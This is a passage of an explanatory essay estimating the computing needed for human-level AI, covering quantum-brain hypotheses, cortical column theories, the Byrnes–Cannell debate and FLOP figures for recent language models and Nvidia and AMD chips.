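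In Fisher's account, an enzyme splits a molecule containing two phosphorus atoms into two phosphate ions with entangled spins. Outside the neurons, six phosphates join nine calcium ions to form a Posner molecule. The molecule tumbles about 10^11 times a second, so magnetic disturbances from nearby water average out, and Fisher estimated that the spins could stay coherent for about a day. Neurons then absorb the molecules. Whether two of them bind depends on their spins. A bound pair soon breaks up and releases calcium, which makes the neuron pass on stronger signals. If molecules in two neurons are entangled, binding in one neuron changes the chance of binding in the other.

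| What is in superposition | Estimate by | Time before decoherence |
|---|---|---|
| A neuron firing and not firing | Tegmark | 10^-20 to 10^-19 seconds |
| A kink at two places in a microtubule | Tegmark | 10^-13 seconds |
| Tubulin in two shapes | Hagan and colleagues | 10^-5 to 10^-4 seconds |
| Tubulin in two shapes, shielded by gel | Hagan and colleagues | 10^-2 to 10^-1 seconds |
| Phosphorus spins in a Posner molecule | Fisher | 10^5 seconds |

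Fisher's proposal deals with decoherence better than the others, but every step in the chain has to work. When he wrote, nobody had established that Posner molecules exist in real body fluids. His most striking evidence was a report that mother rats behaved differently depending on which of two lithium isotopes they ate. The isotopes are chemically almost identical but have different nuclear spins. Fisher considered it essential to repeat the experiment. Ten years later, *Spin quantum computing, spin quantum cognition* (Adams and Petruccione, 2025) still described the proposal as a hypothesis.

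Even if Fisher is right, the brain might not be a quantum computer. His working definition of "quantum cognition" requires only that the spins affect how neurons signal. *Quantum information in the Posner model of quantum cognition* (2017) assumes his chemistry is correct and examines which information-processing tasks the molecules could perform in principle. *Can biological quantum networks solve NP-hard problems?* (2019) concludes that the spins might alter the rates of reactions in the brain but would hardly provide anything like quantum computing.

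### From a quantum molecule to a quantum thought

Some biological molecules probably depend on quantum effects. In some enzymes, for example, protons seem to tunnel through barriers that they lack the energy to cross. But these effects act on one molecule at a time. Wiseman and Eisert stress that a collection of small quantum systems with no coherence between them is no more powerful than a classical computer.

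Hameroff argued that anaesthetics remove consciousness by blocking quantum effects inside proteins. Litt and colleagues answered that every general anaesthetic then in use acts on ion channels that control signals between neurons, and that this explains the loss of consciousness without quantum computing. An experiment showing that anaesthetics also act on microtubules would not show that consciousness depends on quantum computing, because microtubules also have ordinary jobs, such as transport inside the cell.

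Litt and colleagues compared explaining thought through quantum mechanics to explaining bird flight through the bonds between atoms in feathers. Feathers depend on those bonds, but the shape and stiffness of the wing explain flight. They argued that the signals between neurons similarly explain thought. Recording the time of each spike to within about a millisecond captures nearly all the information it carries, so quantum events, which are much faster, would mostly be noise.

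They also asked what use an animal would have for a quantum computer. Quantum computers are known to need far fewer steps for problems such as factoring, which people do slowly and badly. A method that is faster for large problems can also be slower for small ones. In their example, a method that needs 9,000 × n^7 steps for a problem of size n is slower than one that needs 2^n steps until n reaches 54.

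Litt and colleagues acknowledged that none of this proves a quantum brain is impossible. They wrote nine years before Fisher, and their argument from short decoherence times does not apply to nuclear spins. Their strongest point is that nobody has identified a mental ability that needs a quantum explanation.

### Would a quantum brain make AI harder?

Yudkowsky replies to Atkins that the brain had worked the same way all along. This is true but does not fully answer him, because Atkins could say that AI had also been harder than he thought all along. Yudkowsky's position also requires that ordinary computers can reproduce whatever the quantum process contributes to intelligence without needing too much computing power.

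Classical operations could often do the job of quantum effects in the brain. If quantum effects only change the rates of chemical reactions, a programmer can put the measured rates into a simulation. If they only make the brain less predictable, a computer can use random numbers. Wiseman and Eisert think that quantum uncertainty makes human behaviour unpredictable in principle, but they deny that a predictable AI would therefore lack any aspect of intelligence that people value. Patel's vibrations, for example, are a classical process that does a supposedly quantum job with modestly more resources.

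The effect of Fisher's proposal on the estimate depends on how many Posner molecules are entangled. Two have 12 phosphorus spins in total and need 4,096 amplitudes, which is easy to simulate. Nine have 54 spins, more than the 50 qubits that strained the supercomputer JUPITER. If thought relied on large entangled clusters, and no shortcut gave the same results, 10^15 FLOP/s would be far too little. If Penrose is right, no number of FLOP or qops could reproduce human understanding.

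To refute Yudkowsky, someone would have to show that a particular mental ability depends on large-scale quantum processing, and that no practical classical method can match it. Isotope experiments could help with the first part. If changing the nuclear spins in a brain, while leaving its chemistry almost the same, removed an ability, the spins would probably be involved. The second part is harder, since failing to find a classical method doesn't prove that none exists. A person who could quickly factor 600-digit numbers in their head would provide some evidence, because no known classical method can do that quickly.

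However, programs on ordinary processors now write essays and computer code and prove theorems, so these abilities do not require quantum computing, even if the brain uses it. They are not evidence for or against Yudkowsky's other suggestion, that qualia might need quantum effects, because a program can describe the colour red correctly whether or not it experiences anything.

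## Why might an AI need much less computing than a brain?

Modern programs do arithmetic and play chess with far less computing than a whole brain uses, so perhaps a program could do everything else the brain does with far less too. The April 2000 email cites one theory in support of its lower figure, William Calvin's hypothesis about columns in the cerebral cortex.

### Calvin's columns

The cortex is a folded sheet of neurons with about the same area as four sheets of typing paper. Its neurons line up in vertical strings called minicolumns, which have about 100 neurons each and are about 0.03 millimetres apart. The neurons in a minicolumn tend to respond to the same thing, such as a line at a particular angle.

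Calvin (1998), in *Competing for Consciousness*, summarised the theory from his book *The Cerebral Code*. Neurons in the upper layers of the cortex send out sideways fibres that make few connections for about half a millimetre and then many close together. Two active neurons that far apart excite each other, and Calvin expected them to start firing in sync. In his theory, the pair then recruits a third neuron half a millimetre from both, then a fourth, until a triangular grid of neurons is firing in sync. One grid might respond to a banana's yellow colour and another to its curve.

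A patch of cortex that contains one point from every grid is a hexagon half a millimetre across, with a few hundred minicolumns. Calvin compared the firing pattern in a hexagon to a tune in which each minicolumn plays one note, with different tunes for "apple" and "banana". As the grids spread, neighbouring hexagons copy the tune, sometimes with mistakes. Different tunes compete for space on the cortex, and memories and current sensations make some more likely to win. The winners produce most of the next copies, so a thought can evolve by natural selection within seconds. Calvin proposed that a person is conscious of whichever tune is currently winning.

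A plausible reconstruction of Yudkowsky's reasoning is that he divided the brain's figure by the number of neurons in a minicolumn. If each minicolumn plays a single note, a computer might be able to model it with no more computing than one neuron takes:

10^17 ÷ 100 = 10^15 operations per second.

Bostrom considered modules of about 1,000 neurons, for which the same division gives 10^14 operations per second, Moravec's figure. Calvin's hexagons have tens of thousands of neurons each and would give a few times 10^12, but a model with one number per hexagon could not represent the separate notes.

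The reconstruction fits Yudkowsky's numbers but rests on a doubtful assumption. The figure of 10^17 comes from counting synapses, and a minicolumn of 100 neurons has about 500,000 of them. Modelling a minicolumn can take as little computing as modelling one neuron only if nearly all of those synapses carry duplicate signals. Dividing all of the 10^17 by 100 also assumes that the entire brain is made of minicolumns, but they are in the cortex, which has less than a fifth of the brain's neurons. If computing is proportional to the number of neurons, a hundredfold saving in the cortex alone would lower 10^17 only to about 8 × 10^16.

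### Are columns the working units of the cortex?

Vernon Mountcastle discovered cortical columns in the 1950s while recording from the part of a cat's cortex that handles touch. Neurons directly above and below each other responded to the same type of stimulus, and the response changed abruptly about every half millimetre across the cortex. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel extended the idea to the visual cortex. Scientists came to regard the column as an "elementary unit of organization" of the entire cortex, as *The life of the cortical column* recounts. If every column performed the same computation, engineers could work out what one column does and write an efficient program to replace them all.

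Fifty years after Mountcastle's discovery, Horton and Adams (2005), in *The cortical column*, reviewed the research and concluded that the column "may have no function". More recently, Haueis and Margulies (2026), in *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience*, described three problems that seven decades of work have not solved:

- **Columns lack clear edges.** Stained tissue shows no boundaries between Mountcastle's half-millimetre columns. Minicolumns are not self-contained either, since about 90 per cent of synapses connect with neurons more than 0.1 millimetres away.
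- **Many areas are not organised in columns.** In the auditory cortex, for example, the maps of sound features are often confined to particular layers.
- **Columns vary between and within species.** Rats and squirrels have neurons tuned to lines at particular angles but do not group them in columns. About 30 per cent of the squirrel monkeys that researchers examined lacked the columns that separate signals from the two eyes.

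Researchers have not established that minicolumns exist in all areas of the cortex or in all species, according to *The large numbers of minicolumns in the primary visual cortex of humans*, a 2022 study.

The 90 per cent figure is a particular problem for the reconstruction, because if a program has to process every signal that arrives from outside the minicolumn, treating the minicolumn as a unit saves only about a tenth of the work.

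Haueis and Margulies accept that columns exist in some places, but they doubt that the column is the cortex's basic building block. Some neuroscientists look instead for a "canonical microcircuit", a pattern of connections between types of neuron that repeats across the cortex without sharp boundaries. A programmer could write the code for such a pattern once and use it everywhere, which would make the program shorter. It wouldn't make the program faster, because the computer would still have to run the code for every part of the cortex.

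Some researchers still defend the idea that columns are units of computation. Favorov and Kursun (2025), in *Feedforward extraction of behaviorally significant information by neocortical columns*, trained a model of a column in the visual cortex on natural images, and its neurons developed much the same mix of response types as real ones. However, the computation they proposed took a group of seven minicolumns, because a single one had too few neurons. Each neuron in the model's upper layers responds to a different combination of features, so the column's output is a long list of numbers rather than one. The list is somewhat repetitive because the neurons all combine the same limited set of basic features, so a program could save some computing by calculating only those features.

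*A Theory of How Columns in the Neocortex Enable Learning the Structure* (2017) proposes that a single column can learn to recognise complete objects by combining what it senses with where it senses it. Modelling such a column would take far more computing than modelling a neuron, so even if columns are the working units of thought, Yudkowsky's factor of a hundred does not follow.

### Redundancy, evolution and the body

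Neurons are noisy and sometimes die, so the brain may use many of them where a chip could use one reliable part. An AI might also save computing by learning something once and reusing it. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (artificial general intelligence), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2023) gives an example from vision. The visual cortex has hundreds of thousands of small patches, each handling a tiny part of the field of view. He thinks each patch must learn to detect edges for itself, whereas an artificial image network learns one edge detector and uses it everywhere.

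Sharing a detector saves memory and learning, but the network must still apply it to every part of the image, so the amount of arithmetic hardly changes. Some of the brain's redundancy may also help it learn. In a correction added in 2024, Byrnes suggested that most of the cortex's storage capacity might keep track of a vast number of unlikely hypotheses, in case evidence builds up for one of them. Engineers can often compress a large network into a much smaller one after training it, but an AI that has to keep learning may need the spare capacity.

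One argument is that evolution can only modify existing designs, while an engineer can start again. In a later essay, Yudkowsky compared the brain with ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes the cell's fuel. The enzyme may be close to 100 per cent efficient, but it is over 1.5 billion years old and all of the body's chemistry depends on it. General intelligence is much newer, and he did not expect its "software" to reach even 1 per cent of the theoretical maximum efficiency. Byrnes adds that humans have hardly evolved since science began, so the brain's design is probably not ideal for science.

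Jacob Cannell, an engineer with experience in graphics chips and machine learning, replies in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* that evolution has been improving neural networks for half a billion years and has found similar solutions in several separate lineages. AI researchers also arrived at neural networks. Cannell concludes that a dramatically better approach is unlikely to exist. He also argues that the human retina, often called a botched design because its light-sensitive cells sit behind layers of other neurons, works at least as well as the opposite arrangement.

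This convergence is good evidence that neural networks are a sensible way to build a mind, but weaker evidence that the brain's network uses as little computing as possible. Evolution was limited to designs that living cells could build, and it selected for survival and reproduction, not for skill at science or programming.

An AI can also leave out some of what a brain does for its body. Byrnes thinks that dropping irrelevant tasks such as smell might halve the computing needed, but would not reduce it by orders of magnitude. A machine that only reads and writes could leave out vision too, but the visual cortex is 18 per cent of the cortex. A designer would have to drop 99 per cent of the brain's computing to reduce it by a factor of 100 through omission alone.

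More generous assumptions still don't account for the full factor of 100 between the two estimates. Byrnes regards the cerebellum as a huge workaround for the slowness of nerve signals, which a computer would not need. The cerebellum has four-fifths of the brain's neurons, so leaving it out would cut the computing by a factor of five if computing is proportional to neurons, and by less if it is proportional to synapses. He also guessed that at least a tenth of the cortex mainly stores the kind of knowledge found in language models, the programs behind AI chatbots. If an AI could think with that tenth alone, it would need ten times less computing again, for a total factor of 50. But people may well use other regions to think about shapes, tools and movement.

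### Does a fast processor need fewer steps?

In his later essay, Yudkowsky also argued from speed. He assumed that a brain can perform about 100 steps per second when each depends on the one before, while a computer can perform a billion. A fast computer can imitate many slow parts by working through them in turn, but adding more slow parts doesn't speed up a long chain of dependent steps. He concluded that some tasks must take a huge amount of computing in a brain but little in a computer, and that a skilled designer could therefore build general intelligence that uses fewer total operations per second than a brain.

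For example, a computer can search an alphabetical list of a million names by checking the middle name, discarding the half that cannot contain the target, and repeating. This takes about 20 comparisons, each of which depends on the last. A system with time for only one step has to make all million comparisons at once.

Cannell objected that purely serial computing wastes most of a modern chip. A large chip has almost 100 billion transistors. In one clock cycle it can run a single step of an ordinary program, or perform tens of thousands, perhaps hundreds of thousands, of low-precision floating-point operations at once. He also pointed out that today's successful AI systems are highly parallel networks with relatively few layers, much like the brain. This is true of each pass through a language model, but the model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and uses it as input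 for the next, so a long answer also takes many serial steps.

Cannell's objection is mainly about how to use a chip fully, and it does not refute Yudkowsky's claim about the number of operations. A serial method that needs a millionth as many steps is still better even if most of the transistors sit idle. But Yudkowsky gave no such method for thinking in general. A chain of a billion steps a second also uses only a millionth of 10^15 FLOP/s, so an AI that needs the full 10^15 must still do about a million operations at once.

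### Calculators, game consoles and chess

The largest known reductions in computing come from tasks that people understand well enough to program directly. Byrnes gives the example of multiplying numbers on a laptop. The processor can do this in a few clock ticks, but simulating every transistor of a pocket calculator as it does the multiplication takes orders of magnitude longer. He thinks that copying neurons to reproduce thought is similarly wasteful, and that a programmer who understood the brain's methods could reduce the computing needed by perhaps a factor of 100, though he says he has no justification for that number.

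In December 2025 he added an example from video games. The Super Nintendo console of 1990 generally ran at 3 megahertz, or 3 million clock ticks a second. In the 1990s, ordinary 25-megahertz computers could imitate the console well enough to play its games. In 2011, a programmer who wanted a perfect imitation needed a 3,000-megahertz machine, with a clock about 120 times faster than those computers had, and still struggled to run it at full speed.

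This supports Byrnes's point that small details can greatly increase the computing a simulation needs. But the good version still ran on a processor about eight times faster than the original console's, so it saved computing only compared with a perfect copy. Similarly, a program might need a hundredth of the computing of a detailed brain simulation and still do as many useful operations as the brain does.

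Chess programs use methods that no human player could, so they do more than imitate an existing machine. Deep Blue ran at 3 × 10^12 instructions per second, about a three-hundredth of what Yudkowsky allowed for his AI. Paul Christiano said in 2018 that superhuman chess takes a brain "very much smaller than an insect brain". He thought a mind no smarter than a crow, but designed for science and engineering, could conceivably beat people at both.

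Byrnes checked the insect comparison and found it plausible. He guessed that a network in the style of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go, needs fewer than 50 million parameters (adjustable numbers), while a honey bee has perhaps a billion synapses. This compares what they store, not how much computing they do. Such a network applies most of its parameters at each of the board's 64 squares. With 50 million parameters, and one multiplication and one addition for each use, judging a single position takes

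5 × 10^7 × 64 × 2 = 6.4 × 10^9 FLOP.

If each of the bee's synapses carries one signal per second, its brain has 10^9 synaptic events per second. The network therefore does more arithmetic operations for one position than the bee's brain has synaptic events in six seconds.

Cannell attributes the success of game programs to the simplicity of games. A small network can capture everything that matters in Go, and making it larger soon stops helping, so most of a human player's brain is of no use in the game. AlphaZero also trained on far more games than anyone could play in a lifetime. On this view, chess and Go are weak evidence of how much computing is needed to deal with the real world. Christiano himself thought that science makes better use of the brain than chess does, but that nobody knows how much better. If science is more like chess than it seems, an AI might need far less computing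 than a brain to do it.

### Byrnes's estimate of 10^14

Byrnes wanted to know how much computing it takes to run an AI that can do original science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann, three years after people learn how to build one. He treated the brain's own computing as an upper limit and started from Carlsmith's mechanistic method. Carlsmith allowed 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. Byrnes chose the lower number, because the higher one seemed to assume that every neuron has as many synapses as the large cells of the cortex. He also thought 0.1 signals a second more likely than 1, and saw no need to allow up to 100 FLOP for each signal:

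10^14 synapses × (0.1 to 1 signals per second) × 1 FLOP = 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s.

He took 10^14 as a "very conservative upper bound" because he expected good programming to save much more. With his factor of 100, the AI would need only between 10^11 and 10^12 FLOP/s. An Nvidia RTX 4090, then a top graphics card for gaming computers, performs 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s. He gave a 75 per cent probability that one such computer would be enough to run the AI at human speed.

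The allowance of one FLOP per signal is the weakest part of the calculation. Byrnes based it partly on a theory in which the branches of a neuron mostly check whether certain inputs arrive together, which might take much less than one FLOP per signal. But he strongly suspected that the branches do other things too. He also added nothing for learning, which Carlsmith considered one of the largest uncertainties. Byrnes later guessed that learning involves less than 1 per cent of synaptic events.

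Memory could also be a problem. At one byte per synapse, the brain would need 10^14 bytes, thousands of times what the RTX 4090 can hold. Byrnes argued that people know far less than this. He guessed that a tenth of the cortex stores the kind of knowledge found in language models, and that this tenth holds about 10^10 bits. The whole cortex would then hold about 10^11 bits, or roughly 10 gigabytes. Someone who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would accumulate about the same amount. The card can read 1,000 gigabytes a second, so it could read all of that knowledge 100 times a second.

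A reader reminded Byrnes of people with extraordinary memories. Kim Peek was said to have memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word, which might take 3 gigabytes or much more. In 2024 Byrnes raised his limit to 100 gigabytes but kept his probabilities the same. That is more than the card's 24 gigabytes, so the computer would have to keep most of the AI's knowledge in slower memory. This might still work if, as he thinks, most memories are inactive at any moment. People often need a hint before they recall something, which suggests that the brain doesn't search all its memories for every thought.

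### Is the brain near the limits of efficiency?

Cannell thinks the brain is efficient in the sense that engineers could improve it in one respect, such as speed, only by making it worse in another, such as energy use or size. Yudkowsky had written that the brain's computing is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit allows. Cannell took him to mean that a machine could be equally intelligent while using about a million times less energy, without serious drawbacks, and tried to show that this is impossible.

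Cannell assumed that the brain performs 10^14 synaptic operations a second on 10 watts, or 10^-13 joules per operation. He considered a millionth of that, 10^-19 joules, too little for a reliable operation of this kind unless the computer is reversible. He accepted that reversible computers might do better, though he expected them to be slow, very large or hard to build. But 10^-19 joules is about 30 times Landauer's minimum for erasing one bit, so his conclusion holds only if a synaptic operation has to erase many bits, or if erasing a bit reliably takes far more than the minimum.

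How far neurons are from the limit also depends on what counts as one operation. By Karlheinz Meier's figures, one signal at one synapse uses about 3 million times Landauer's minimum for erasing a bit, while a whole spike uses more than 10 billion times that minimum. Byrnes cautions against reading too much into either ratio, because a nerve fibre spends energy carrying a spike from one place to another. Moving a bit does not require erasing anything, so this energy doesn't correspond to any necessary amount of computing.

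Energy efficiency and computing needs are separate questions. A brain could use the least possible energy per operation and still perform a hundred times more operations than necessary. A computer that wastes energy on every operation could still run a program that needs very few of them. Byrnes calculated that a chip using 1,000 times as much power as the brain for the same calculations would need about $2 of electricity an hour, which is less than the local minimum wage.

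Cannell also argues from the history of video games that better software won't greatly reduce the computing an AI needs. Programmers reached the limits of each new console within a few years, and nobody will ever run a modern game engine on an Atari 2600. But those programmers knew exactly what they wanted a game to do and could see at once whether it worked. Nobody has an equally complete description of intelligence, so AI programmers may take much longer to find the best methods.

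Even if Cannell is right about efficiency, 10^15 operations per second could be enough, because he estimates that the brain performs only 10^14 synaptic operations per second. He was disputing the idea that an AI could do vastly better than the brain and become superhuman within days by rewriting itself. His more serious objection to an estimate like Byrnes's is that ordinary chips are bad at the brain's kind of operation.

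### Brain-like networks on graphics chips

Graphics chips reach their advertised speeds when they multiply full tables of numbers. Each neuron in the brain connects to only a small share of its neighbours, so to use the chip at full speed, a programmer has to fill in the missing connections with zeros and multiply those as well. In a comment on Byrnes's essay, Cannell estimated that this turns 10^14 synapses into at least 10^15 table entries, most of them zeros. Updating all of them 100 times a second takes at least 10^17 FLOP/s.

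This matches Bostrom's figure for the brain, which was also based on 100 updates a second. Cannell put the equivalent at 10^16 in his own essay. In both estimates, nearly all the operations are multiplications by zero or updates without a signal. The same network might therefore count as 10^14 operations a second on hardware designed for sparse connections and 10^17 on a graphics chip.

Memory speed adds to the problem. A graphics chip works best when it can fetch a parameter once and use it for many inputs. A single mind running in real time supplies only one set of inputs at a time, so the chip must fetch each parameter again for each set. Cannell estimated that a brain-like network would have to move 10^14 bytes a second, which would take 100 RTX 4090 cards.

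Byrnes answered that the AI can store the brain's knowledge in compressed form instead of storing every synapse. Cannell replied that a compact network typically uses all its parameters for every question, while a large, sparse one can use only the few it needs. So if the brain uses many synapses to save computing, compressing its memory would require more FLOP.

They tested this against GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model with 175 billion parameters. Byrnes estimated that one forward and one backward pass through the model, as in training, takes 3 × 10^11 FLOP. If a tenth of the cortex does similar work, and the whole cortex runs at 10^14 FLOP/s, a thought that lasts 0.3 seconds takes 3 × 10^12 FLOP. By this count, the compact GPT-3 uses a tenth as much computing as the brain, the opposite of what Cannell's argument predicts.

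Cannell counted about 8 × 10^11 FLOP for GPT-3. For the brain he got 3 × 10^11 or 3 × 10^12, depending on whether it runs at 10^13 or 10^14 FLOP/s, and he called the result roughly a tie. He also credited the brain with learning language from perhaps a hundredth of the data. The comparison can't settle much, because it assumes that one pass through GPT-3 does about as much as 0.3 seconds of human thought, and neither of them had a way to measure that.

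### A program that exists and a program that people can find

Yudkowsky later claimed that far less than 10^15 operations per second could be enough. In a conversation that Byrnes quotes, he thought a superintelligence could probably run a human-level mind on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. Byrnes knew of no written justification for this and found it implausible. The chip could not do even a few operations on each pixel of a modest video, which at 640 by 480 pixels and 30 frames a second has 9 million pixels a second. The 286 can also address only 16 megabytes of memory, which Byrnes doubted is enough for everything a person needs to know.

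Yudkowsky would not have been surprised if people eventually got a general AI to run on a home computer from 1995, but he thought that getting close might take them a hundred or a thousand years. The computer scientist John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", similarly believed that the computers of decades earlier would have been fast enough if people had known how to program them.

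Both men distinguished having fast enough hardware from knowing what to run on it. If 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, then a suitable program exists mathematically, but that doesn't help anyone write it. There are about 10^241 programs only 100 bytes long, so trying them one by one is hopeless. The people who wrote Super Nintendo emulators had working consoles to take apart and test. Neuroscientists also have working brains to study, but they cannot yet read a program out of them.

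Machine learning can find programs automatically, but the search itself takes computing, and the resulting network may be much larger than necessary. Byrnes put this kind of failure first in his list of ways his estimate could be wrong by a factor of a thousand or more. Researchers might miss an important principle that the brain uses, make up for it with more computing power, and still not have found it years later. His estimate of 10^14 FLOP/s could then be enough in principle, even though every AI that people knew how to build needed at least 10^17.

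## How much computing do today's AI systems use when they run?

Byrnes feared that people might only know how to build AIs that need 10^17 FLOP/s or more. The language models of 2025 and 2026 whose sizes are public need far less. One of the largest can write 50 tokens (about 37 English words) a second on roughly 5 × 10^12 FLOP/s, which is 1/200 of the 10^15 FLOP/s Yudkowsky allowed for his seed AI. But Byrnes was thinking of an AI that could do original science, so the comparison also depends on what these models can do and how many copies have to work on a problem.

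### Two FLOP per active parameter

A language model turns text into lists of numbers and passes them through many layers. In each layer, it multiplies the numbers by its parameters and adds up the products. Each parameter therefore takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so

FLOP per token ≈ 2 × active parameters.

Active parameters are the ones the model uses for a given token. Older models generally used all their parameters for every token. Many recent ones are "mixtures of experts", which split parts of the network into many small networks, called experts, and use only a few for each token.

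The French company Mistral released a model of this kind, Mistral Large 4, in October 2026. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, an article on the release, the model uses only 4 of its 128 experts at each step, plus one that is always active. Exame's *Mistral lança modelo de IA focado em empresas* (2026) takes its figures from the documentation for the preview version, which had 1.05 trillion parameters in total and 49 billion active ones. The description that Mistral published with the final version gives about 52 billion. Either way, the model needs about 10^11 FLOP per token, and at 50 tokens a second it needs

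10^11 × 50 = 5 × 10^12 FLOP/s.

The same calculation works for any model of known size. Mistral (2025) lists 41 billion active parameters for its previous large model, and the company lists 6 billion for the much smaller Mistral Small 4. *DeepSeek-V4*, a technical report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a large model, Pro, and a small one, Flash. For comparison, the table includes Meta's Llama 3 405B from 2024, which uses all its parameters for every token.

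| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | FLOP/s at 50 tokens a second | 10^15 is larger by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 4 | 119 billion | 6 billion | 6 × 10^11 | 1,700 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 1.3 × 10^12 | 770 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 675 billion | 41 billion | 4.1 × 10^12 | 240 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 4.9 × 10^12 | 200 |
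| Mistral Large 4 | 1.05 trillion | 49 to 52 billion | 5 × 10^12 | 200 |
| Llama 3 405B | 405 billion | 405 billion | 4.1 × 10^13 | 25 |

The leading closed models are missing because their makers do not publish their sizes (Shiller 2026, *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*). A model running at this speed would need 10 trillion active parameters to use 10^15 FLOP/s, about 200 times as many as Mistral Large 4. It seems unlikely that any of the closed models is this large, but outsiders cannot check.

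The rate of 50 tokens a second is arbitrary. People speak about 2.5 words a second, or a little over 3 tokens, and at that rate Mistral Large 4 would need only about 3 × 10^11 FLOP/s. But people also see, move and think about things other than the next word while they talk, so the speed of speech is a poor measure of how fast they think.

### Attention and long texts

The rule of two FLOP leaves out attention, the step in which a model compares the current token with earlier ones to find what is relevant. Each new token requires more comparisons as the text gets longer. If the model compares every token with all the earlier ones, doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the total computation attention requires.

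Attention adds little computing in short texts, and Erdil (2025) treats it as negligible in *Inference economics of language models*, a study for the research group Epoch AI. In very long texts, however, attention uses more computing than everything else, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). DeepSeek's engineers reduced this computing by compressing the record of earlier tokens. Some layers merge small groups of tokens into single entries and compare the current token only with the most relevant entries. Other layers merge much larger groups and use all the resulting entries.

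With a text of a million tokens, V4-Pro needs only 27 per cent as many FLOP per token as DeepSeek's previous model, V3.2. We can use this to estimate how far the rule can be off. V4-Pro needs 9.8 × 10^10 FLOP per token for its parameters alone, so V3.2 must need at least

9.8 × 10^10 ÷ 0.27 = 3.6 × 10^11 FLOP per token.

V3.2 has 37 billion active parameters, so the rule gives only 7.4 × 10^10. At this length, that estimate is too low by a factor of five or more.

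### Chip speeds and precision

A single modern chip can perform more than 10^15 operations a second, depending on how precise the numbers are. Shiller, a researcher at the organisation Rethink Priorities, lists these peak rates for two of Nvidia's AI chips:

| Size of each number | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | not supported | 1.8 × 10^16 FLOP/s |
| 8 bits | 4 × 10^15 | 9 × 10^15 |
| 16 bits | 2 × 10^15 | 4.5 × 10^15 |
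| 64 bits | 6 × 10^13 | 4 × 10^13 |

The rates for 4 to 16 bits apply only if half of the numbers in a table are zeros, in a pattern that lets the chip skip them. With ordinary tables, the chips reach half these rates, so a B200 performs about 4.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers. This is more than four times Yudkowsky's figure for an AI. With 64-bit numbers, the same chip reaches 1/25 of his figure. He did not specify a precision, but in 2000 people usually rated supercomputers by their speed with 64-bit numbers.

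An 8-bit number can have at most 256 values, while a 64-bit number has about 16 decimal digits. Multiplying longer numbers takes more circuitry, just as it takes longer on paper. Multiplying two 2-digit numbers takes 4 single-digit multiplications, and multiplying two 8-digit numbers takes 64. A chip of a given size can therefore do many more multiplications at low precision.

Language models can use low-precision numbers because each result is a sum of thousands of products, and many of the rounding errors cancel out. A program that calculates a planet's path in millions of small steps needs more digits, since errors in early steps affect all the later ones. An 8-bit FLOP is as useful as a 64-bit FLOP for running a language model but may be useless for calculating the planet's path. If Carlsmith is right that 8-bit numbers are precise enough to model the brain, 8-bit rates are the natural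 ones to compare with his estimates.

Lower precision also saves memory, even when it doesn't save time. DeepSeek stores the experts in its V4 models as 4-bit numbers, but current chips multiply a 4-bit number by an 8-bit one no faster than they multiply two 8-bit numbers. DeepSeek's engineers expect that future chips could do these multiplications a third more efficiently.

### Why the hardware has to be larger than the arithmetic suggests

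A single B200 can do arithmetic fast enough to run hundreds of copies of Mistral Large 4, but it does not have enough memory for even one. All of the parameters have to be in memory, including the 95 per cent that are inactive for any given token, because the next token may need different experts. Compressed to 4 bits per parameter, the model takes up about 610 gigabytes, and Lautier reports in *Mistral Large 4* that Mistral asks for four B200s or the newer B300s to run it. Four B200s have a peak rate of 1.8 × 10^16 FLOP/s on dense matrices of 8-bit numbers, about 3,600 times what the model needs to write 50 tokens a second.

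Reading the parameters from memory takes time as well. In Erdil's simplest case, a model on one chip, the time per token is whichever of these is longer:

- bytes of parameters ÷ bytes the chip can read per second
- 2 × parameters × number of users ÷ FLOP/s of the chip

For example, Llama 3 8B has 8 billion parameters, which take up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits each. An H100 can read 3.35 × 10^12 bytes a second, so it needs 4.8 milliseconds to read them all. The arithmetic for one user takes 0.016 milliseconds. Once the chip has read a parameter, it can use it for every user, so it could serve about 300 users at once before the arithmetic took as long as the reading. Companies therefore run many conversations together, and a person with a private copy would leave most of the chip idle.

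Adding chips speeds up a model's answers only up to a point, because the chips have to exchange partial results about four times in every layer and the delay grows with the number of chips. Erdil's formula for this delay implies that a single user of the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 gets the fastest answers from about 26 H100s, which can generate around 240 tokens a second. At that speed the model performs 3.4 × 10^13 FLOP/s, about a thousandth of the chips' combined capacity. A company with 26,000 chips could run a thousand copies at this speed, but it couldn't combine the chips to run one copy a thousand times faster.

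Measurements on a real machine show the same pattern. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) reports how fast DeepSeek's small model ran on a server with four AMD MI250 accelerators, which came out in 2021. Their combined peak rate is about 1.4 × 10^15 FLOP/s at 16 bits, close to that of the machine Yudkowsky had in mind. The last two columns below apply the rule of two FLOP to the measured speeds.

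| Task | Tokens per second | FLOP/s | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing for one user | 89 | 2.3 × 10^12 | 0.2% |
| Writing for 64 users | 1,327 | 3.5 × 10^13 | 2.4% |
| Reading long inputs | up to 10,431 | 2.7 × 10^14 | 19% |

The server reads much faster than it writes because it has the whole input in advance. A model can process the entire input in one pass through its layers, but it needs a separate pass for every token of the answer (*Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*, 2026).

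### Are these systems "reasonably intelligent"?

DeepSeek-V4-Flash can therefore run 64 conversations at once on a machine of about 10^15 FLOP/s, with each conversation getting 21 tokens a second. DeepSeek reports that with enough time to reason, this model matches two closed models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro, on reasoning tests. It does worse than the larger V4-Pro on factual knowledge and on the hardest tasks that involve using software. V4-Pro comes close to the newer GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and DeepSeek estimates that it is three to six months behind the best closed models.

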